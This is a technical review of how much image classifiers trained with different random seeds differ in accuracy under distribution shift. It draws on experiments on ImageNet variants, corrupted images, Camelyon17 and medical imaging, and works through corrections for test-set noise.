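Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments tested models only on images from the same distribution as the training data. Other research suggests that models with equal held-out accuracy should also perform about equally under distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on unshifted ones. For many kinds of shift, the points lay close to a single line.

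They plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so differences near 100% are stretched out. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Main change | Models | R² |
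|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New images, same recipe | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | New images, same recipe | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Images from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
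| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | New images, same recipe | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, shifted | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW satellite images | FMoW, shifted | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | iWildCam, shifted (pretrained models) | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | iWildCam, shifted (models trained from scratch) | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

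On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift, but not away from it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, held-out accuracy determines accuracy under shift to within one percentage point for all models trained in the standard way on the original data.

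They also offer a simplified mathematical explanation. It represents two classes as round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. The shift moves the clouds closer together, widens them, and adds a displacement in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly parallel to any given boundary, so the displacement hardly affects accuracy. The other two changes affect every classifier in the same way, multiplying its held-out accuracy by a constant on the probit scale.

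This rule roughly predicts how much accuracy varies between seeds under shift. In one simulation by Miller and colleagues, the constant is 0.7, which turns a held-out accuracy of 95% into a shifted accuracy of 87.5%. Two runs 0.1 points apart at 95% would then be about 0.14 points apart under shift, while the same gap at 75% would shrink to about 0.08 points. If real images followed this rule, changing the seed would matter about as little on shifted images as on held-out ones. D'Amour and colleagues measured larger increases in variation between seeds than the rule predicts, especially on corrupted images.

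The two sets of measurements can both be right, because a good fit across very different models still leaves room for differences between seeds. If the shifted accuracies of the models on a plot have a standard deviation of 15 points, an R² of 0.996 means they typically fall nearly one point from the line, about ten times Picard's seed spread on ImageNet. Each model on the plots is normally represented by a single run, so the scatter already includes any seed variation. The high R² values show that this variation is small compared with the differences between weak and strong models, but two runs of the same network could still differ by half a point.

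Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, models that scored 95% on held-out data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The R² was 0.40, and averaging ten seeds for each model left it almost unchanged at 0.39, so seed variation alone doesn't explain the missing trend. The R² was also low, at 0.44, for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images. Some models pretrained on other data followed a different line. The trend was also much weaker in an earlier version of iWildCam, in which some held-out photographs came from the same bursts as training photographs.

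The trend can even reverse, so that models that do better on familiar images do worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can cause this when combined with image features that are irrelevant to the label.

Jordan does not extend his conclusion to shifted test sets. The estimated true spread among his ImageNet runs was clearly larger on sketches, other renditions and ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs, and he left the reason open.

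## Whether the spread under shift is real or test-set noise

On ordinary photographs, nearly all the variation that Jordan measured between runs was noise from a finite test set. Test sets of sketches and corrupted photographs are also finite, so noise could explain a wide spread in those scores too. Jordan's formula for the true spread can show whether it does, but the formula requires each run's result on every image. If a paper gives only average accuracies, readers can still calculate the most that noise could contribute.

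### A thousand networks on five test sets

Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet from scratch. He used an ordinary recipe of 100 epochs at 192 by 192 pixels, with a learning rate that rose to 0.5 by the second epoch and then fell linearly to zero. When he tested the networks at a resolution of 256 pixels, their accuracy on the validation set averaged 71.0%. He then tested them on four more test sets and estimated the true spread on each.

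| Test set | True spread (points) | Spread relative to validation | Variance relative to validation | Spread relative to V2 | Variance relative to V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1 | 1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 | 5.3 | 28 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | 5.3 | 28 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 7.6 | 57 | 3.6 | 13 |

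Jordan writes that Sketch has 13 times the variance of V2, and that each of the three shifted sets has at least six times the variance of V2. Both statements are correct, but variance is the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation, which is in percentage points, is 3.6 times as large on Sketch as on V2.

With unlimited test images, two runs picked at random would differ in accuracy by about 0.3 points on sketches and about 0.04 points on ordinary photographs. Jordan calculates that a batch of 50 runs will on average contain a pair more than one point apart on sketches.

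A thousand runs are enough to establish the large spreads on Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but not the small ones on the validation set and V2. The observed variance is typically off by about 4.5%. On the validation set, where the observed spread was 0.118 points, an error of that size is about half the true variance that remains after subtracting the noise. The true spread could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.05 points on the validation set, and from zero to about 0.1 on V2. Even under the least favourable assumption about noise, the range is 0.24 to 0.28 points for Sketch, 0.15 to 0.21 for ImageNet-R and 0.13 to 0.22 for ObjectNet. The absolute figures for these three sets are therefore much more trustworthy than any ratio with validation or V2 in the denominator.

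ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover far fewer classes than the other three sets. A run may be unusually good at some classes and bad at others, and these differences cancel out less over 113 classes than over 1,000. This could account for part of the extra spread on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but it doesn't affect Sketch. Jordan gives no validation spread for the classes that ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover.

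Sketch contains flipped and rotated copies of some images, but the formula assumes that every image is drawn independently. If a network tends to be right on both copies or wrong on both, the estimate comes out too high. Duplication can't account for all of the estimated variance of 0.066, though. Even if every sketch had one exact copy in the set, it would add at most 0.05, which would leave a true spread of more than 0.12 points.

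### Whether the same runs do well everywhere

Jordan also checked whether runs that score well on one test set score well on another. R² was below 0.01 for nine of the ten pairs formed from five test sets. Three of those nine correlations were still statistically significant: validation with ImageNet-R, validation with Sketch, and V2 with ObjectNet. With 1,000 runs, even a correlation of about 0.06 reaches the usual threshold for significance.

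The exception was ImageNet-R with Sketch, where R² was 0.14, a correlation of about 0.37. Jordan inspected the images and suggests that the two scores move together because both sets contain many sketch-like pictures. This is further evidence that the spread is real, since noise from two unrelated sets of images would not be correlated. Some of the correlation may come from the same line drawings appearing in both sets. But test-set noise weakens the correlation, so the runs' true accuracies may be more strongly correlated than an R² of 0.14 implies.

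Across runs, accuracy on Sketch had no detectable relationship with accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001, p = 0.34). A run that is better than others at recognising drawings is apparently no better at recognising a chair lying on its side. If this holds generally, it makes little sense to call one seed's network more robust without naming the kind of shift.

Jordan presents the gap between Sketch and V2 as confirmation of a theory from *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2024). The paper separates shifts that only change how often familiar situations occur, such as more animals photographed indoors, from shifts that add situations the training data could not have included, such as night scenes after training on daytime ones. Its analysis of a simple linear classifier implies that, without pretraining, runs should vary more under the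 second kind of shift. The order of the five spreads fits this prediction. But sketches are also much harder for these networks than V2 photographs, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty.

### The most that noise could contribute on corrupted photographs

Jordan did not test his networks on ImageNet-C, where D'Amour and colleagues found the widest spreads in 2020. Their paper reports average accuracies and uncorrected spreads, rounded to a tenth of a point. Jordan's formula needs more information, but these figures are enough to calculate an upper limit on the noise.

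With independent errors, all the variation between runs is noise, and its size depends on the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the images, where *p* is again the share of runs that classify an image correctly. For a fixed average accuracy *a*, this sum is largest when every image has the same *p*, equal to *a*. The noise in the accuracy on *n* images therefore has a standard deviation of at most

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

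For ResNet-50 on the most severe pixelation, *a* is 0.197 and *n* is 50,000, so the limit is 0.18 percentage points. The runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 13 times the limit. Test-set noise therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variance between runs.

The table gives the same calculation for the other tests. Its last column is the true spread that remains if noise is as large as possible.

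| Network and test | Average accuracy (%) | Observed spread (points) | Largest possible noise (points) | Smallest true spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50, motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0.32 | None shown |
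| BiT, pixelation | 55.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| BiT, contrast | 46.2 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| BiT, motion blur | 51.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| BiT, brightness | 72.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | None shown |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.3 |

Under pixelation, contrast and motion blur, the spread is far too large to be test-set noise in either ResNet-50 or BiT. It is largest under pixelation for ResNet-50 and under contrast for BiT, so the seed's effect depends on the model as well as the type of corruption.

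The result for brightness is less clear. The ResNet-50 figure of 0.3 could have been rounded from anything between 0.25 and 0.35, and using 50 runs adds about 10% uncertainty. The true spread is probably above zero, because the formula's upper limit on noise is generous. On ordinary validation images, that limit is 0.19 points, but the total spread among the ResNet-50 runs was only 0.11. For BiT, noise alone could explain the brightness result.

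Correcting for noise also changes how to interpret the much-quoted factor of 22, which divides the 2.4-point spread on heavily pixelated images by the 0.11-point spread observed on validation images. Noise contributes almost nothing to the 2.4 but may account for most or all of the 0.11. If ResNet-50 had the same true validation spread as Jordan's ResNet-18, the factor would be about 70. If its true validation spread were close to zero, the factor would be very large and meaningless. It is therefore more informative to report the 2.4-point spread than the factor.

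The eight runs in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also vary more than test-set noise can explain. Their average accuracy on ImageNet-C is about 35%. The benchmark's 75 corrupted versions all show the same 50,000 photographs, so noise in the average can't exceed 0.21 points. The observed spread was 1.00 points, or 0.50 without the unusually good eighth run. However, the method randomly shuffles, flips and transposes some of the network's weights during training, so the seed controls more than it does in ordinary training, and ordinary runs might vary less.

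### ObjectNet

For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, test-set noise could produce a spread of up to 0.32 points, which is more than the observed 0.2 points. But the actual noise could be much lower. If every run correctly classified the same 25.9% of the images and failed on the others, average accuracy would be unchanged, but the noise would be zero because no image would have an uncertain outcome. Average accuracy alone is compatible with any noise level from zero to 0.32 points, so the observed spread could be entirely noise or entirely real.

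A test on individual images removes this ambiguity because it takes into account how many runs get each image right. D'Amour and colleagues ran a permutation test of this kind on ResNet-50 and BiT. For both networks, they found clear evidence of real differences between runs on ObjectNet but detected none on the ordinary validation images. For BiT, the p-value was below 0.001 on ObjectNet and 0.474 on the validation images.

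The published disagreement rates for BiT support the same conclusion. When only one of two runs labels an image correctly, the two runs disagree. Pairs of BiT runs disagreed on 25.3% of ObjectNet images, so the images that only one run in a typical pair got right make up at most that share. This lowers the upper limit on test-set noise from 0.37 points to 0.26, well below the observed spread of 0.5. The same reasoning doesn't help with ResNet-50, whose runs disagreed on half the images, often by choosing different wrong labels. The BiT runs also used three kinds of starting weights, so their real differences may not all come from the seed.

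The ObjectNet spreads from the two experiments are close, at 0.179 points for Jordan's ResNet-18 and 0.2 for the ResNet-50 of D'Amour and colleagues, but only the 0.179 is corrected for noise. The 0.2 is also rounded, and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. If noise contributed 0.15 points, for example, an observed spread of 0.2 would correspond to a true spread of about 0.13. The true spreads need not match, because the experiments used different networks. Both experiments show that the runs really differ, probably by one or two tenths of a point.

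Miller and colleagues, responding to the 2020 results in their study of the linear trend across models, also found substantial variation on some ImageNet-C corruptions and fairly clean trends on others. They accepted that accuracy may vary more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but found that ObjectNet accuracy was still broadly predictable from ImageNet accuracy. A true seed spread of 0.18 points is too small to disturb such a trend.

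### Other experiments with many seeds

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) ran a smaller experiment in *ResNet strikes back*, training ResNet-50 with 100 seeds using a modern 300-epoch recipe. The runs averaged 79.72% on the validation images, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. On V2 they averaged 67.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and scores from 67.39% to 68.69%.

The variation is more than twice as large on V2, but Wightman and colleagues point out that V2 is also smaller, with 10,000 images instead of 50,000. If all the variation were noise and the images were equally uncertain, a test set one fifth the size would have √5 times the spread, or 0.22 points instead of 0.10. Test-set size alone would therefore explain almost the whole difference. A true spread of 0.071 points, Jordan's estimate for V2, would make up only about a tenth of the variance there, which is too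 little to detect with 100 runs.

Individual seeds' scores varied as expected from noise. The best run on V2 was average on the validation images. Seed 0, which Wightman and colleagues used for their published model, was 0.13 points above average on the validation images and 0.09 below average on V2. They describe the correlation between the two scores as limited and recommend reporting results on several datasets. Their experiment supports the finding that runs are nearly interchangeable on familiar images, but they did not test the 100 runs on larger shifts such as drawings, corruptions or unusual scenes.

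There is much less evidence on vision transformers. Picard's 50 transformer runs from 2021 have only validation scores. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on V2, ImageNet-R, Sketch and a set of especially difficult photographs, but used only three seeds for each training method, too few to estimate a spread.

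Those runs also differed in length, because training stopped once validation accuracy had gone 25 epochs without improving noticeably. For one method, two runs that differed only in seed stopped at epochs 145 and 290. Across fifteen runs of that method and its variants, the share of accuracy that survived the shift rose with training length, with a correlation of 0.978. But longer training looked slightly worse when Ponnock instead compared each model's shifted accuracy with the level predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

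Such a stopping rule may therefore produce real differences between seeds just because some runs train longer. Jordan's networks all trained for 100 epochs, so training length can't explain the spreads he found.

The measurements show a real spread for severe pixelation, contrast changes and motion blur, for sketches and other renditions, and for ObjectNet. For brightness changes, a real spread is likely in ResNet-50 but unproven in BiT. For V2, the spread is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. All of this evidence comes from ResNet-family networks, including BiT. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable many-seed measurement of a vision transformer on shifted images.

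## Whether held-out accuracy can identify the more robust run

Among the 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 that Jordan trained, validation accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on each of the other four test sets. Keeping the run with the best held-out score would therefore have done little to select a more robust one, even though Miller and colleagues found a linear trend between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift across weak and strong models.

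### Why the linear trend disappears among seeds

The two findings are compatible because changing the seed barely changes held-out accuracy. A line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift can explain differences under shift only if the models also differ in held-out accuracy.

Jordan's figures suggest that the line could explain very little, although he did not make this calculation himself. Suppose that each extra point of held-out accuracy brought one extra point on ImageNet-Sketch. His runs had a true spread of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, so the line alone would give them the same spread on sketches. Their true spread on sketches was 0.257 points, so the line would account for 0.034²/0.257², or less than 2%, of the variance. The rest must come from differences that held-out accuracy hardly reflects.

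The same line explains far more when the models vary more. If *b* is its slope, *s* the true spread of held-out accuracy and *e* the typical distance of a model from the line, then

R² = *b*²*s*² / (*b*²*s*² + *e*²)

With a slope of 1 and the two spreads above, *e* is about 0.255 points. The table keeps *b* and *e* fixed and changes only how much the models differ in held-out accuracy.

| True spread of held-out accuracy (points) | R² with accuracy on Sketch |
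|---|---|
| 0.034 (runs that differ in seed) | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.997 |

The larger values are optimistic, because real architectures probably scatter more widely around the line than seeds do.

### What test-set noise does to the correlation

Noise in the validation score weakens the relationship further. Validation accuracy among Jordan's runs had an observed standard deviation of 0.118 points, so true differences account for 0.034²/0.118², or about 8%, of the observed variance. Noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of that share, so the measured correlation would be at most about 0.29 even if a run's true held-out accuracy completely determined its accuracy on sketches. If each additional point of true held-out accuracy added one point of accuracy on sketches, the measured correlation would be about 0.04.

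ImageNet-V2 allows a check on this reasoning, because *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted the linear trend there to 50 pretrained models. On that line, a network with 71% validation accuracy, like ResNet-18, gains about 1.08 points on V2 for each point on the validation set. The true spread in held-out accuracy would then explain about a quarter of the true variance on V2. With noise in both scores, the measured correlation would be roughly 0.04, too weak to be significant even with 1,000 runs. Jordan found no significant correlation between accuracy on the two sets, as one would expect if the linear trend held exactly.

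The weak but significant correlations he found between validation accuracy and accuracy on Sketch and ImageNet-R must lie between about 0.06 and 0.1. Correcting for noise in the validation score gives a true correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, or an R² of 5% to 12%. If the correlations are positive, runs that are truly better on photographs also tend to be slightly better on drawings. The estimate is rough because the true held-out spread is uncertain.

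Experiments with 50 runs, like the one by D'Amour and colleagues, can reveal very little about whether held-out accuracy identifies the more robust run. A correlation across 50 runs must reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the runs vary as little as the ResNet-18 copies, noise limits the measured correlation to about 0.29 even when the true relationship is perfect, so researchers would miss it about half the time. Detecting the one-for-one relationship on Sketch would take more than 5,000 runs. A weak correlation in 50 runs is therefore poor evidence that accuracy and robustness are separate qualities of a run.

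The correlation of 0.47 among the 30 BiT runs is above this limit, but their mixed starting weights or the wide margin of error could explain that.

The reason for the weak correlation doesn't matter when choosing a model. Assuming the one-for-one relationship, picking the run with the best validation score out of 50 ResNet-18 runs would gain only about 0.02 points on sketches. Picking by the score on Sketch itself would gain about half a point on new sketches.

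### Inverse relationships on Camelyon17

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the linear trend can also reverse in practice. (ID means in-distribution, or familiar, data, and OOD means out-of-distribution, or shifted, data.) Their main example is Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides from different hospitals.

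They started from ten copies of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, which the makers of the WILDS benchmark had trained with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer from random weights using ten seeds and ten training lengths, from one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

They also trained a more varied set of last layers, in groups of 24. For each layer, they calculated which changes in the network's features would most affect its output, and they penalized pairs of layers in the same group that were sensitive to the same changes. This pushed the layers to rely on different features.

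Among the ordinary classifiers, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on the new hospital's slides. Teney and colleagues report this trend for nearly all ten networks, although the differences in held-out accuracy were small and they had to enlarge some of the plots to see it. The trend was much clearer among the varied classifiers, which covered a wider range of accuracies. Their accuracy on the new hospital's slides rose with held-out accuracy up to a point and then fell, which suggests that beyond that point the classifiers were learning details specific to the training hospitals.

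The falling trend came mainly from the number of epochs, and retraining with another seed changed the results little. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, the points formed a nearly vertical line because held-out accuracy was almost the same while accuracy on the new hospital varied widely. On Camelyon17, held-out accuracy was therefore uninformative for choosing between seeds and misleading for deciding when to stop training.

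Teney and colleagues explain the inverse relationship with a simple linear model. In this model, some features relate to the correct answer in the same way everywhere, while others equal the answer plus an amount of noise that depends on where the data come from. Using an additional feature of the second kind reduces error on familiar data but increases it on shifted data if the noise changes enough. The same structural conflict arises when a classifier uses the background to recognise birds.

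Tests on five more datasets, with ten seeds per training method, showed inverse relationships of varying strength between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift in four of them. One is Waterbirds, a set of partly artificial pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. Comparing each run's best epoch for held-out accuracy with its best epoch for accuracy under shift showed a clear trade-off between the two accuracies. These plots also combine seeds with epochs and training methods, so they don't show that a seed with higher held-out accuracy does worse under shift.

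### The charge of biased model selection

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they chose their models too narrowly. The studies they criticize include a large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues, which reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Researchers often train every model for the same large number of epochs, which hides any robustness that a model had earlier and then lost. They also plot many architectures together, and differences between architectures can hide a falling trend within each. Some keep only the models with the best held-out accuracy, so they can't discover that a discarded model was more robust.

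The last criticism is the strongest, because it applies whatever the true relationship is. A study that keeps only models with 98% to 99% held-out accuracy will find almost no correlation because the range is so narrow, as it is among seeds. The criticism is weaker against the linear trend itself, since Miller and colleagues included models of widely varying accuracy and listed Camelyon17 as an exception.

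The disagreement is also smaller than the paper's title suggests. Teney and colleagues expect held-out accuracy to work well under small shifts such as ImageNet to V2, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how common inverse relationships are. They note that specialised methods beat all their classifiers on both familiar and new hospitals, so the task itself does not force the trade-off. Baek and colleagues acknowledged reports of negative correlations and left them for later work. Naganuma and colleagues later varied the training settings more widely and, according to Teney and colleagues, found more varied relationships than a single line.

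### Predicting robustness from agreement

If held-out accuracy can't identify the better run, unlabelled shifted images might help. A hospital usually has plenty of slides from its own scanner but few that a pathologist has labelled. Baek and colleagues proposed using agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, because measuring it requires no labels.

"Agreement-on-the-Line" plotted how often each pair of models agreed on shifted images against how often they agreed on images from the training distribution. Where accuracy followed the linear trend, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept on the probit scale. This was true of neural networks but not of other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. An engineer can therefore fit the line to neural networks' agreement and use it to predict their accuracy on shifted images.

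Baek and colleagues describe two versions of the method. ALine-S has three steps:

1. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on familiar and on shifted images.
2. Convert these figures to the probit scale and fit a line.
3. Apply the line to each model's held-out accuracy.

For example, the agreement line for V2 has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A held-out accuracy of 76% is 0.706 on the probit scale, so the prediction is 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, which corresponds to an accuracy of 66.0%. The line fitted to actual accuracies gives 64.0%, so the prediction is 2 points too high.

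ALine-S can't help choose between seeds because it applies the same rising line to every run's held-out accuracy, and so ranks the runs exactly as held-out accuracy does.

ALine-D also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the shifted images. For models *i* and *j*, with all quantities on the probit scale, it assumes that

average shifted accuracy of *i* and *j* = their shifted agreement + slope × (their average held-out accuracy − their held-out agreement)

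Each pair of models gives one such equation, and three or more models give enough equations to solve for each model's shifted accuracy. If several runs have equal held-out accuracy and agree equally often on familiar images, the one that agrees most with the others on shifted images gets the highest estimate. This could identify the better run when the runs make different mistakes, because they then agree more often on correct answers than on wrong ones. But if most runs label the bird by its background, the run that uses its shape will disagree with them and get a lower estimate.

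| Shifted test set | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error of ALine-D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 |
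| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 |

The method's average error on V2 is about 30 times the true seed spread of 0.071 points. The method could still rank the runs correctly, since an error common to all runs leaves their order unchanged. But the results come from collections of many architectures, and they show only that the method can separate models that differ by several points.

Baek and colleagues also applied ALine-D to snapshots of a single ResNet-50 taken during ImageNet training, and its average error on V2 was 3.61 points. The snapshots range from a barely trained network to a finished one, so their held-out accuracy varies far more than that of finished runs with different seeds.

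### The nearest test among runs of one model

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports the experiment closest to a comparison of seeds. The researchers trained a new final layer many times on top of a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. They varied one source of randomness at a time: the layer's initial weights, the order of the data, or which 10% of the training images each run received.

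The agreement line matched the accuracy line only when the runs had different initial weights. When they differed in data order or data subset instead, the runs agreed almost as often on shifted images as on familiar ones, so the method overestimated their accuracy under shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error of ALine-D, as a percentage of the true accuracy, was 15% with random initial weights, 37% with random data order and 36% with random subsets. In networks trained from scratch for many epochs, any of the three sources of variation was enough to make the lines match.

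Fine-tuning runs that start from the same large pretrained model and differ only in data order may share most of their mistakes. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that their predictions are correct.

However, the number of epochs also varied in every experiment, because seeds alone would not have produced enough variation in held-out accuracy to obtain a meaningful line. The experiment therefore shows which runs are useful for estimating accuracy under shift, but not whether agreement can be used to pick the best of several equally trained runs.

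### Ten methods compared across architectures

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for predicting accuracy on unlabelled shifted data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. They measured success by the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' actual accuracies. The table gives the results for the four methods that performed best overall.

| Shifted test set | Confidence threshold (ATC) | Stability under image changes (NI) | Agreement | Label comparison (COTT) |
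|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.933 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.961 | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.987 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.742 | 0.859 | 0.926 | 0.885 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.845 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.513 | −0.637 | 0.668 |

ATC sets a confidence threshold using labelled familiar images, then counts the shifted images on which the model's confidence exceeds it. NI checks whether a model's answer stays the same after small changes to the image. COTT compares the labels a model predicts for shifted images with the true labels of familiar ones.

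All four do well on the ImageNet test sets. On Camelyon17, agreement has a correlation of −0.637, so the models it ranks higher tend to perform worse. Predictions were also poor on the three subpopulation-shift datasets, where at most one of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7.

Yu and colleagues calculated these correlations across architectures because engineers usually choose from a mixed pool of models. The ImageNet pool consists of 109 published models with different architectures. Some other pools also vary the seed. The CIFAR-10 pool has 19 architectures with three seeds each, and several others combine two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five seeds.

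Even there, a high correlation is almost no evidence that a method can rank models that differ only in seed. A pool of 30 models might consist of six groups of five seeds, with no overlap in accuracy between groups. A method that ordered the groups correctly but ranked the seeds within each group at random would still have an average rank correlation of 0.97. In the CIFAR-10 pool, such a method would reach 0.998.

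Yu and colleagues mention that earlier papers usually reported correlations above 0.95 within a single architecture, but such correlations do not necessarily compare different seeds. In one comparison, Baek and colleagues predicted the accuracy of a single ResNet-18 on many types and severities of corruption and obtained a rank correlation of 0.995. This shows that a method can distinguish light corruption from heavy corruption, which is much easier than ranking several runs on the same images.

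None of these experiments was designed to rank fully trained runs that differ only in seed. Researchers could test such rankings with little compute by calculating each method's scores for a large set of existing models and comparing them with actual accuracy on corrupted images or sketches.

Until then, labelled shifted images are the most dependable way to identify the more robust run, and the number needed depends on the shift. Suppose exactly one of two runs is right on 20% of the images. For ResNet-50 under severe pixelation, where two runs typically differ by 2.7 points, about 1,100 labelled images would make that gap twice its standard error. For ResNet-18 on sketches, where the typical gap is 0.3 points, reaching the same ratio would take nearly 90,000 images, more than ImageNet-Sketch contains.

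## Spread across subgroups, hospitals and cameras

Few hospitals could label tens of thousands of images to find out which of two runs works better on a new scanner. D'Amour and colleagues used much smaller groups of images in their medical experiments, one with only 109. Runs of equal quality can easily score several points apart on so few images, so these results need more careful reading than those on ImageNet and its variants.

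### Retinal photographs from an unseen camera

One of the two experiments used a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network ten times on retinal photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random initial weights of the fine-tuning stage. Such models are meant for places with too few eye doctors, where the camera may differ from those in the training data. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth.

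The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Across the ten models, AUC varied more on the fifth camera's 287 photographs than on the standard test set of 3,712. To rule out the small number of photographs as the explanation, D'Amour and colleagues compared the standard deviations of AUC on the two sets, allowing for the uncertainty in each. The difference was 2.47 times its standard error, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

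This p-value is evidence that scores vary more on the new camera, but not that the models' true quality does. A test set with one-thirteenth as many images has about 3.6 times as much noise, so the two standard deviations should differ even if all ten models are equally good on every camera. The comparison, as the paper describes it, allows for imprecision in the two standard deviations but doesn't subtract the noise from either. A rough calculation, assuming ten models and equally difficult photographs, suggests that noise alone would produce a gap of two to three standard errors.

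D'Amour and colleagues also compared calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the frequency of disease. Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration curves for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the fifth. This is better evidence that the seed changes how a model processes unfamiliar photographs. But ten models form 45 pairs, and the researchers presumably chose this one for its striking contrast, so it is weak evidence of how much two runs typically differ.

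### Skin conditions by skin type

The other experiment used ten models that identify skin conditions from photographs and differ only in the initial weights of the fine-tuning layer. D'Amour and colleagues measured their accuracy separately by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). All the photographs came from the ordinary test set, but the separate scores show how accuracy would change under subpopulation shift, such as one skin type becoming more common among patients.

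Accuracy varied more within single skin types than on the whole test set, particularly for types II and IV. D'Amour and colleagues checked this with another permutation test, this time shuffling the skin-type labels among the photographs to produce random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. The test therefore accounts for group size, unlike the camera comparison.

| Skin type | Test images | p-value | Largest possible noise at 70% accuracy (points) |
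|---|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 | 4.4 |
| Whole test set | About 4,080 | – | 0.7 |

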